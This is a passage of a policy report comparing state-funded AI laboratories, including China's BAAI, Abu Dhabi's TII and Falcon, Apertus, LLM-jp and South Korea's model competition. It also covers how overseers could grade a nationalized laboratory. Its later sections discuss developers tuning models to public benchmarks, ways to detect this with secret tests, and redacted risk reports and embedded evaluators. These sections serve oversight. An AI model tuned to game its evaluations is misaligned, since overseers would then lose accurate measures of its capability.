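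The export controls don't explain the difference either. Companies faced them too and, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), responded by making training more efficient. In March 2025, according to the *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the United States added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. By then BAAI had been behind for at least two years. Zhipu was added to the list two months before BAAI and still produced GLM-5.2.

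A second explanation is that nobody asked the institutes to lead. Chan (2026) argues in testimony to Congress, *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and schools and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence. Chan's newsletter, High Capacity, describes the state laboratories as having a supporting role in basic research, standards and training. In 2023, for example, the Shanghai laboratory led six companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, in drafting national standards for language models. Public funding also fits this explanation. A 2025 draft plan for Beijing's main technology district (Beijing Municipal Government, *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*) offered model companies up to 300 million yuan a year in computing subsidies, nearly twice BAAI's average annual funding in its first two years.

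This explains the institutes' recent work better than their early work. BAAI was clearly trying to lead in 2021. When China wrote its national AI plan in 2017, officials thought of AI mainly as a set of applications such as face recognition, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so they are very unlikely to have decided then who should build the best chatbot. At least one institute also has an explicit mandate to pursue general intelligence. CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes a state-backed body, founded in 2020 with room for 1,000 staff, that has no other mission. It hasn't produced a leading model, but its director distrusts large language models and chose another approach, so this is a poor test of what a mandate can do.

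Incentives are probably the most important of the three. The founder of DeepSeek owns 81.6% of its Chinese operating company, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), whereas a BAAI scholar received $75,000 a year and no shares. Once language models became valuable, the people who knew how to build them had a strong financial incentive to start companies. Those companies had to keep improving or lose their customers, in a market that War on the Rocks compares to a knife fight. If BAAI fell behind, it could work on something else, and nobody's personal wealth depended on that choice.

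Selection also affects the comparison between companies and state institutes. Chinese companies and laboratories had produced 79 large models by May 2023, by MERICS's count, and most are now forgotten. Two well-funded start-ups, Baichuan and 01.AI, gave up on building the largest models, much as BAAI did. The best of several dozen companies will usually beat the best of four or five institutes even if the two groups are equally good on average, and a government that put all its AI work into one laboratory would have only one attempt.

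The state has not been absent from the companies, either. WireScreen traces 18.1% of Moonshot's Chinese company to government bodies.

### Falcon's rise in Abu Dhabi

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the applied research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council. Its ten research centres work on subjects from cryptography to robotics. In May 2023 it released Falcon-40B, a model with 40 billion parameters. The model immediately ranked first among open models in a ranking by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

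The ranking slightly overstated Falcon's standing, because Hugging Face soon found that its software had scored Meta's rival LLaMA model far below its published result on one of the four tests. Falcon's performance was still remarkable for a three-year-old institute, and much of it came from careful data preparation. TII's researchers showed that filtering text from the open web strictly enough and removing duplicates could make it as good for training a model as the hand-picked collections of books and articles that others relied on.

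Meta's Llama 2 overtook Falcon-40B in July. In September TII released Falcon-180B, which narrowly beat Llama 2 and took back first place among open models. It was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, a little more than was used for DeepSeek-V3, a much better model released 15 months later. Progress across the whole field in those months explains part of that difference. Even in 2023, though, Falcon-180B was generally weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, which had used about five times as much computation.

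To stay at the top, TII would have had to grow very fast. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, in July 2024, used ten times as much computation as Falcon-180B. TII went in the other direction. The largest Falcon language model since then appears to have 34 billion parameters, and recent ones are smaller still:

- Falcon H1R, from January 2026, has 7 billion parameters and competes with larger open models at reasoning, according to Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026).
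- Falcon-H1 Arabic took first place in a ranking of Arabic models the same month, as MEA Tech Watch's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026) reports.
- Falcon Perception, which finds objects in images, has only 600 million parameters. The Technology Innovation Institute (2026) says it rivals Meta's leading model for this task.

These choices make sense for a small country. American and Chinese companies have less reason to build the best Arabic model, and a small model can run on a hospital's or factory's own computers. But TII now competes for first place in narrow categories.

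Computing may have been a tighter limit for TII than for BAAI. The United States began restricting chip exports to some Middle Eastern countries in August 2023. TII could partly avoid the problem by renting computing, as it did when it trained the Falcon models on Amazon's cloud. Because it never had to build and run a large cluster of its own, it gained less experience of doing so.

### MBZUAI and the reliance on foreign researchers

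The UAE's other main developer is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the government founded in Abu Dhabi in 2019. Its president, Eric Xing, was born in China and came from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 2023 MBZUAI helped build Jais, an Arabic and English model, with the Emirati technology group G42 and the American chip company Cerebras.

In September 2025 MBZUAI released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Like the Shanghai laboratory, MBZUAI had started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon objected that some of the questions used to test K2 Think had been in its training data and that the comparisons with other models were unfair. A few months later MBZUAI trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch and published its training data and intermediate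 versions as well as its parameters. Publishing all of this makes the model valuable to other researchers, but it was not close to the best models of the time.

Both institutions depend on foreigners, as most of the UAE's economy does. The paper describing the first Falcon models has 14 authors, most of whom came from abroad. MBZUAI recruits professors from leading universities around the world and offers its students free tuition and a living allowance. It has also opened research offices in Silicon Valley and Paris, presumably because some of the people it wants won't move to Abu Dhabi.

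Neither TII nor MBZUAI appears to publish its salaries, but both have a reputation for paying well, and the UAE has no personal income tax. For someone who is not an American citizen and so owes no US tax on the income, a $250,000 salary there is worth about as much after tax as just over $400,000 in California. That is competitive with pay at a university or in an ordinary technology job, but probably not with the share awards at a frontier laboratory.

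High pay also failed to keep the Falcon team together. Three of its researchers left in 2023 to found Adaptive ML, a Paris company that helps businesses tune open models. Another, Guilherme Penedo, went to Hugging Face and led work on an even larger collection of filtered web text. The UAE lost these researchers' skills, whereas China kept those of the WuDao researchers who left for start-ups.

Meanwhile, the Abu Dhabi government has bought shares in two leading AI companies, OpenAI and xAI, through its investment firm MGX. G42 is also building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI to use. These deals will probably give the country more access to frontier AI than Falcon will.

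### How far these cases apply to a takeover

China and the UAE started their institutes with a budget and a few well-known scientists, rather than by taking over a frontier company. A government that nationalized Anthropic would start with a full staff, a leading model and paying customers, so the institutes' failure to stay at the frontier is weak evidence that a leading company would quickly lose its place after being nationalized. It is better evidence against the idea that a government could found a new laboratory and catch up, since both governments had money and considerable freedom over hiring, and neither stayed at the frontier for long.

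The departures are more relevant to a takeover. Researchers left BAAI and TII just when their skills had become valuable, and a nationalized laboratory's staff would already have valuable skills on the first day. How much departures matter depends on why the government wanted the laboratory. Beijing could be content when WuDao's researchers started companies, because it mainly wanted a strong Chinese industry and it can restrict their travel. A government that nationalized a laboratory to control the most capable models would have failed if its former employees built the next one elsewhere.

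The Shanghai laboratory's example also suggests that a state laboratory that fell behind could take the best open model and train it further, which is far cheaper than starting again. But its rivals could always download the same model. The best open model is also currently Chinese, so security officials might well forbid an American laboratory to use it.

China has not tried to take over an AI laboratory, which may be its strongest hint about whether a government could run one. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to use licences, official access to models and control over computing long before seizing a laboratory, partly because seizure could damage the incentives that made the companies good. This caution is informative because Chinese officials know both their institutes and their companies well. It is a weaker guide for Washington, which has fewer ways to direct a company it doesn't own.

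## Public AI laboratories in Europe and East Asia

Governments in Europe and East Asia have also funded large language models, mostly with sums that a frontier laboratory spends in a few days. University researchers built sound models, but these were about two years out of date when they were released. A South Korean start-up with fewer than 30 people achieved the best result for the money, using computing supplied by the government. The government then dropped the start-up from the programme.

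### BLOOM

BLOOM, a language model published in July 2022, was the first large attempt to match a leading commercial model on a public computer. Hugging Face coordinated the more than 1,000 volunteer researchers who took part. French public bodies contributed computing worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris, where 384 Nvidia A100 chips trained the model for nearly four months.

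BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3, and could write in 46 languages. But GPT-3, by then two years old, was still generally better in English. The BLOOM team had also fixed the model's size too early to use DeepMind's Chinchilla results, which were published 18 days after the training run began. Those results implied that a model about a third the size would have been a better use of the same computation.

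BLOOM was the product of a one-year research workshop and had no second version. Hugging Face moved on to models that write code. The first model paper from Mistral, the French company that became Europe's leading developer, listed three people who had worked on BLOOM among its 18 authors. Two other BLOOM contributors went on to work on Falcon. France therefore got much the same return from BLOOM as Beijing did from WuDao, for far less money.

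### Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17 and dozens of other contributors.

According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the launch of CSCS's Alps supercomputer, with about 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, prompted researchers to ask whether a public machine could train a large model. Alps avoids some of the sharing problems of the American laboratories' computers because its software divides it into separate clusters, and engineers can move processors between them. CSCS gave the project's cluster extra processors when a deadline was near.

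The model has two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text is not in English. The team used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had refused AI crawlers, even if they refused after the text was collected. Training the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 chips, for a total of 6.74×10^24 FLOP.

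Utilization was about a third, close to what Oak Ridge achieved in its tests on Frontier. But at the best measured speed, 4,096 chips would have finished training in 59 days, and the team considers 90 days realistic even with everything set up. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the delays. Other scientists' jobs slowed the shared storage, so the engineers moved the training data to faster disks. Processors kept crashing because of an operating system bug that the system's developers had fixed in 2022, but the newest version CSCS had approved for Alps lacked the fix. At one point the project was checking so many websites for refusals that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack.

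Meta had trained Llama models of the same size on about the same amount of text, so the two are unusually comparable. The table gives scores from Hernández-Cano and colleagues for the finished chat models. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta, 2024) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
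| Mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 |
| Common sense in many languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

Apertus is much weaker in most subjects, and a shortage of computing for the main run cannot be the reason. The team had not yet used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with answers a computer can check, and this probably explains much of the gap in mathematics and programming. But Apertus was already about 11 points behind Meta's model on general knowledge before post-training. The strict rules on data presumably hurt its performance, and Meta had run many more experiments. The same rules would probably hurt a state laboratory's model to a similar degree, unless the laboratory licensed the missing material.

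Apertus was cheap. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the public contribution at over 10 million chip-hours, which also covered research on other models. SATW's *Compliant by design* puts the electricity for training at more than a million Swiss francs, and a critic quoted by SwissCommunity complained that the project cost 10 million in total. That total is plausible, since 6 million chip-hours would cost about $12 million to rent at $2 an hour.

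A year later, people had downloaded Apertus four million times and its community manager knew of at least 70 deployments, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim 2026, Swissinfo). The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents that it does not want to send to a foreign company. But an engineer at Artificialy, a firm that builds products on Apertus and likes it, estimated that the first version was two years behind the best American models at launch. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added image and audio understanding and improved reasoning. Version 2.0 is due in 2027. One of the project's leaders told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

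### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute has been Britain's national institute for data science since 2015, and added AI to its remit in 2017. It has never trained a leading language model, but it belongs in the comparison because it shows what can happen to a public institute whose purpose is unclear.

Five universities and a research council founded the Alan Turing Institute, and many of its researchers kept their university posts. It worked on subjects from air traffic control to health data. Critics complained from at least 2023 that it had largely missed the rise of language models. In 2023 the government set up what became the AI Security Institute to test frontier models, instead of asking the Turing. The research council's reviewers asked for changes to the Turing's governance, but in 2024 the council still gave it £100 million for five years.

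Britain's Alan Turing Institute began cutting projects and jobs to concentrate on fewer subjects. In December 2024 more than 90 employees signed a letter saying they had no confidence in its leaders. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to put defence and national security first, suggested that it needed new leadership, and made clear that it could lose funding. Staff filed a complaint with the charity regulator, warning that the institute might collapse. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September, and the institute has since devoted much more of its work to defence and security.

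The Alan Turing Institute had considerable formal independence, but it depended on public money, and a minister could redirect it with a letter. Staff who had joined to study health or online safety had not chosen to work at a defence institute. A nationalized AI laboratory would face the same risk of redirection, as CAISI did in 2025.

### LLM-jp

Japan's National Institute of Informatics organises LLM-jp, an open group that began in 2023 with about 30 researchers from universities and companies. In December 2024 it published a model with 172 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 2.1 trillion tokens. The model did better on Japanese tests than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was by then about two years old. Training took roughly 2.2×10^24 FLOP, a third of what Apertus used.

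Some of the computing came from an economy ministry programme that in 2024 set aside about 8.4 billion yen ($56 million) for seven teams, including LLM-jp and several start-ups. Japan now seems to be moving from university groups to companies. In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported a plan to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a new company that would build a much larger model, backed by SoftBank, the AI developer Preferred Networks and others.

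### South Korea's competition

South Korea chose companies from the start and made them compete. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that 15 groups applied in 2025 and the science ministry picked five, those led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The government would judge them every six months, eliminate the weakest and give the survivors more computing, until two remained. The target was about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

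In the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from Naver and SK Telecom for the three other teams and spent about $45 million on data. It also offered each team around $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. The Korea Times (2025) put the state's investment at about 200 billion won ($136 million). Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at about $350 million, an amount OpenAI planned to spend on computing every two and a half days in 2026.

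The ministry removed NC AI, which came last in January 2026. It also removed Naver, which had passed the benchmark tests but, according to Digital Today, failed the criteria for independence. Naver's model used parts of Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound. Kan and colleagues report that the ministry settled the rule on such parts only after the teams had submitted their models. To fill the gap, the ministry admitted Motif Technologies, a start-up founded in February 2025.

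Motif then built the best Korean model. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. That put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). It also ranked ahead of the best open models from American companies. Motif had raised $17 million and had access to 768 Nvidia B200 chips. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3 cost about $15 million, including experiments.

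In August the ministry eliminated Motif. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, experts' opinions for 35 and users' for 25. The best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks and 5 points apart with users, so a team that led on benchmarks could still lose to one that users preferred. The ministry said Motif did worse on usability and practical application. Kan and colleagues report that it came last with both experts and users, and that the users knew which company had made each model. But Han and Kim (2026), who obtained the detailed results for the news site Edaily, write that the experts gave it competitive scores.

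The ministry also asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tuned its model to the tests. Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

The decision makes some sense as a way to spread AI through Korean industry, because SK Telecom and LG have customers and Motif has hardly any, but little sense as a way to approach the frontier. The government wanted both, and its scoring system favoured spreading AI through industry.

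LG, SK Telecom and Upstage will each get about 1,000 B200s for the second half of 2026. The ministry puts the rent at about 40 billion won ($30 million) a team. On the day of the August decision, the vice science minister said the gap with the world's best models had narrowed, while Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because the gap was still significant. Both can be true, since the Korean models improved quickly and the world's best models improved too.

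### Shared European computing

The European Union has concentrated on buying computers for others to use. EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU, member states and companies, co-owns supercomputers across the continent. Its largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips and cost around €500 million, including several years of running costs. EuroHPC chose the site in June 2022 and expected to start installing the machine in 2023. JUPITER opened in September 2025. It has about 1.4% as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of that year, and many research projects share it.

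The EU then planned a series of AI Factories, centres that give start-ups and researchers computing time and advice. The European Commission promised to buy and install at least nine new AI supercomputers for them in 2025 and 2026. In December 2024, EuroHPC selected LUMI-AI, in Finland, as one of the first, but the contract came only in September 2026. It was the sixth for an AI Factory, according to *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026). Because the contract took 21 months, LUMI-AI will almost certainly miss the 2026 deadline.

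The machine will cost €387.8 million, split equally between EuroHPC and the countries behind the Finnish centre. Bull, a computer maker that the French state recently renationalized, will supply it. Public ownership gives France a say over the company that assembles the machine, but the processors will still come from AMD in the United States.

AI gigafactories are supposed to be much larger, with about 100,000 chips each. The Commission announced plans for four or five in February 2025 and had received 76 expressions of interest by June. It promised a formal call for proposals by the end of the year, then postponed it to 2026 because the EU first had to change the law governing EuroHPC. None appears to have opened yet. Even at full size, a gigafactory would have less than a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2, xAI's newer cluster.

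### Results for the money

| Model | Who built it | Computing | Approximate cost | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Volunteer researchers | 384 A100s for nearly 4 months | €3 million of computing | Generally weaker than GPT-3, then two years old |
| LLM-jp 172B, 2024 | Research consortium | 2.2×10^24 FLOP | Part of a $56 million programme, plus other grants | Better in Japanese than GPT-3.5, then two years old |
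| Apertus 70B, 2025 | University consortium | Up to 4,096 GH200s for about 3 months | $10 million to $15 million | About two years behind the best American models |
| Motif 3, 2026 | Start-up using state-supplied chips | 768 B200s | $15 million of computing | Tenth in the world |

Motif came closest to the frontier relative to its budget. But it is the best of six Korean teams, and the government also paid for the others, so a fairer estimate of its cost is a large part of the $350 million. The university teams also had other goals. Apertus and LLM-jp published their training data as well as their parameters, which helps other researchers and trains students but doesn't improve the models' test scores.

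Still, Motif spent about as much on computing as the Swiss and built a far more competitive model. Motif had newer chips, could learn from another year of published methods, and was free to concentrate on performance. This suggests that a government short of money should supply chips to several small, focused teams, which South Korea did well, and judge them mainly on their models.

### The case that most states cannot reach the frontier

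Many governments became more interested in having their own models after American restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, August 2026) argued that most states cannot guard against such a loss of access by training frontier models themselves. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing used for frontier AI, and a state cannot acquire the leading laboratories' know-how with money alone.

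Woodward and Rogoyski accept that older capabilities quickly become cheap. Better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a country that accepts being two years behind would need only an eighth of the original computation. Improvements in chips would lower the cost further. This fits the record of Apertus and LLM-jp well, but a state that relies on the saving will always be building a model that is behind the frontier. They recommend that most countries spend tens to hundreds of millions of dollars on running and adapting open models on their own computers.

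The argument is right about the total cost but probably exaggerates the cost of the final run. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of 2026's Claude models needed, would be about 15 times the size of Apertus's. At the same efficiency and rental price, it would cost roughly $180 million and occupy all of Alps for nearly a year. Many countries could afford that, but few could also pay for the experiments needed to decide what to train, or attract the people to run them.

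South Korea plans a larger, separate frontier programme from March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. This is in addition to 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in the 2027 budget, according to Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the rest for data, and that companies must match the investment. The 3.9 trillion won works out at about $290,000 a chip, so it presumably also covers buildings, power and running costs.

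Even if each chip were worth ten H100s, the cluster would have only about 6% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The stated aim is to compete with the best Chinese open models, which is more realistic than catching up with OpenAI. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, director of an AI policy centre at Gachon University, who pointed out that the first programme was also meant to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

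## Judging whether a government laboratory is keeping up

Every year, the US Energy Department grades the contractors that run its laboratories. The grades can expose bad management, but a laboratory could earn good ones while falling behind its rivals. The overseer of a state AI laboratory would need faster measures, the most important of which requires comparing the laboratory with a competitor.

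### The annual report card

The Department of Energy's Office of Science has used its present grading system for its ten laboratories since fiscal 2006. According to the department, officials score each contractor from 0 to 4.3 on eight goals and publish the results as letter grades. A B+ means that the contractor met expectations. The table shows the department's *Argonne National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* beside the cards for the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Brookhaven National Laboratory.

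| Goal | Who scores it | Argonne | Princeton | Brookhaven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research results | Offices that pay for the research | A | A- | A- |
| Building and running research facilities | Offices that pay for the research | A- | B+ | B+ |
| Managing research programmes | Offices that pay for the research | A- | B+ | B+ |
| Contractor's leadership | Heads of the Office of Science | B+ | A- | B |
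| Environment, safety and health | Site office | B+ | B+ | B+ |
| Business systems | Site office | A- | A- | B |
| Maintenance | Site office | A- | B+ | A- |
| Security and emergencies | Site office | A- | A- | A- |

The department also sets each laboratory a few "notable outcomes", specific results due that year. A contractor that misses one gets less than a B+ for that part of its work. Berkeley Lab (2026) says its divisions and senior leaders help suggest the next year's outcomes, so a laboratory has some say in its targets.

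Grades affect the contractor's fee, but only slightly. The Department of Energy's *Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2025) for Jefferson Lab puts $3.35 million at stake. If operations are satisfactory, an A+ for science earns all of it, a B+ earns 91% and a C+ earns 75%. Leadership counts for a quarter of both the science and the operations score. Take a contractor with 3.6 (A-) for science, 3.2 (B+) for operations and 2.3 (C+) for leadership:

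- Science: 0.75 × 3.6 + 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 3.3, which earns 91% of the fee.
- Operations: 0.75 × 3.2 + 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 3.0, which reduces the payment to 95% of that.
- Fee earned: 0.91 × 0.95 ≈ 86%.

With 3.6 for leadership too, the contractor would have earned 94%. Poor leadership would therefore cost it about $250,000.

The contract itself is a stronger incentive. High scores can earn a contractor extra years, and low ones can lead the department to put the contract out to competition. It did this after several years of poor grades at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, and a new company took over in January 2025. The University of Chicago was a partner in both the old company and the new one. *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (WTTW News, 2026) reports that Fermilab's grades for project management and leadership then rose from C+ to B, but that reviewers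 criticised its weak financial systems and a projected budget gap of $29 million. By contrast, Berkeley Lab had received an A- or better on every goal for four years running (Berkeley Lab, 2024).

The grades separate well-run laboratories from badly run ones, but the fees barely do. Fermilab's contractor still earned 91% of its fee, compared with 94% for Argonne's, and the whole payment was about 0.5% of Fermilab's budget. The nuclear weapons laboratories have larger fees, but their contractors earn similar shares of them. Livermore's contractor received about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million for 2025, according to *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore* by Tri-Valley CAREs, a local watchdog group that criticises the laboratory's safety record.

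An AI laboratory could do well under this system while falling behind faster rivals. To meet expectations for research results, a laboratory has to carry out its plans, do high-quality work and advance the department's mission. Reviewers can lower the grade to a B if some of the research has "become uncompetitive", but a contractor with Bs in everything still earns 84% of its fee.

The grades also arrive late. If a laboratory began to slip in October, at the start of the fiscal year, its grades would not show this until about 14 months later, which is twice the lead that jhallard estimated American laboratories had over Chinese ones. And the grades cover only the contractor, so officials are not marked down if the government takes eight months to clear a new researcher.

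### Six faster measures

The most direct measure is how many months the laboratory is behind the best private or foreign model. To calculate it, an overseer needs one scale for all models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, using a formula like those that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

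expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The lag is the time since the first rival reached the state laboratory's current ability score. If the laboratory's best model scores 160 in December and a company's model reached 160 in June, the lag is six months. This figure is only approximate, because if the best models gain 15 points a year, an error of 3 points changes the lag by 2.4 months.

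The overseer must also compare models at the same stage of release. Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. If a rival held a model back for three months, a state laboratory that compared its own unreleased model with the rival's public ones would overstate its position by up to three months.

The other five measures come from the laboratory's own records:

- Share of job offers accepted. The overseer counts only candidates who also had an offer from a frontier company. If 12 out of 20 accept, the rate is 60%, but with so few people the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Managers could also raise the figure by approaching only people who were sure to accept.
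- Departures of senior researchers. Before the year starts, outside experts name the 50 people whom the laboratory can least afford to lose, so that managers cannot decide afterwards that those who left were unimportant. The overseer then counts how many leave and records where they go.
- Median days to clear a hire. This is the time from accepting an offer until half of all recruits have the access they need. People who are still waiting must count. If 40 out of 100 recruits got access within 90 days and 60 are still waiting after 200, the average for finished cases looks excellent, though most of the recruits cannot do their jobs.
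- Utilization. A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6×10^24 operations. If 10,000 chips with a peak of 2.5×10^15 operations per second finish in a week, utilization is 40%. The overseer should also check how many chips sit idle between runs, because utilization leaves them out.
- Days from a research decision to a started run. The overseer takes the date on which someone with authority approved an experiment and the date on which the computers began it, and calculates the median for all experiments above a certain size.

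The last of these would probably give the earliest warning. jhallard expects that the government would not see the first slowdown after a takeover and that employees would barely be aware of it. Asking the staff would be a poor substitute for checking the logs. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) also treated staff surveys as weak evidence when it reviewed an Anthropic report on automated research.

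### Tuned benchmarks, missing rivals and secrecy

A laboratory that knows how officials will test its models can train for the tests. In April 2025 a special version of Meta's Llama 4, tuned for conversation, reached second place in a popular ranking based on users' votes. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd. An overseer can detect some of this tuning by writing new tests and keeping them secret. If the state laboratory's model drops from 80% on a public test to 65% on a new one of equal difficulty, while rivals' models drop from 80% to 77%, the laboratory has probably tuned its model to the public test.

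Tests also become less useful when every good model gets nearly everything right, because a model six months behind can then look as good as the best. METR found that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly reaching this point, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

A state monopoly would be harder to judge, because there would be no domestic private model to compare with its own. Foreign models would help only if their owners released them. The overseer could instead compare the laboratory's progress with the field's past rate. If its methods kept halving the computation needed for a given result every eight months, as the field's have recently, it would need an eighth as much after two years. If each halving took 12 months, it would need a quarter, twice as much as the old trend predicts. But nobody could be sure whether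 the laboratory had become worse or the remaining improvements were harder to find.

An overseer with only one laboratory to study would lose the comparisons that can cast doubt on an estimate. From Anthropic's models alone, METR estimated the company's speed-up at 1.9 times and would have had no reason to doubt it, but the estimate was only 1.4 when other companies' models were included. METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

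Secrecy affects even well-meant public reports. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. METR could judge this because Anthropic had shown it the private version. A state laboratory would probably classify such a document, and anyone who leaked it could go to prison.

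### What outside evaluators would need to see

In autumn 2026 AI companies began letting evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Six of them have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

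METR's earlier study of the speed of Anthropic's research had weaker terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR's team was small, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. One member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed their work. A state laboratory's evaluators would face the same conflict of interest, since the companies they compared the laboratory with might want to hire them.

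OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work with a handful of models. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on each request for more access, and forbids it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

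Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that evaluators cannot read internal Slack messages and can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These evaluators mainly check safety, but similar access, along with the computing logs, the hiring records and permission to question any employee in private, would let them calculate all six measures. Testing finished models would not be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss dangers that arise earlier in development. They would also miss failed training runs, which produce no finished model.

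Ideally, the same evaluators would work inside the state laboratory and its private rivals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. With similar access, an evaluator could tell Congress that the state laboratory was, for example, four months behind the best unreleased model, without revealing whose model it was. But the companies might refuse if they thought the information would reach a government competitor. Evaluators would also need security clearances, which could take most of the laboratory's first year.

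SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, the organisation is small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. If the laboratory were state-run, Congress could guarantee evaluators' access by law. The social ties would be harder to avoid, because most people who can judge training runs have friends or former colleagues who conduct them. Funding may also be difficult. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators.

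### A hypothetical first year

Suppose the government takes over a leading AI company and hires a contractor to run it, while private rivals keep operating. All the figures in this scorecard are invented, including the thresholds for action.

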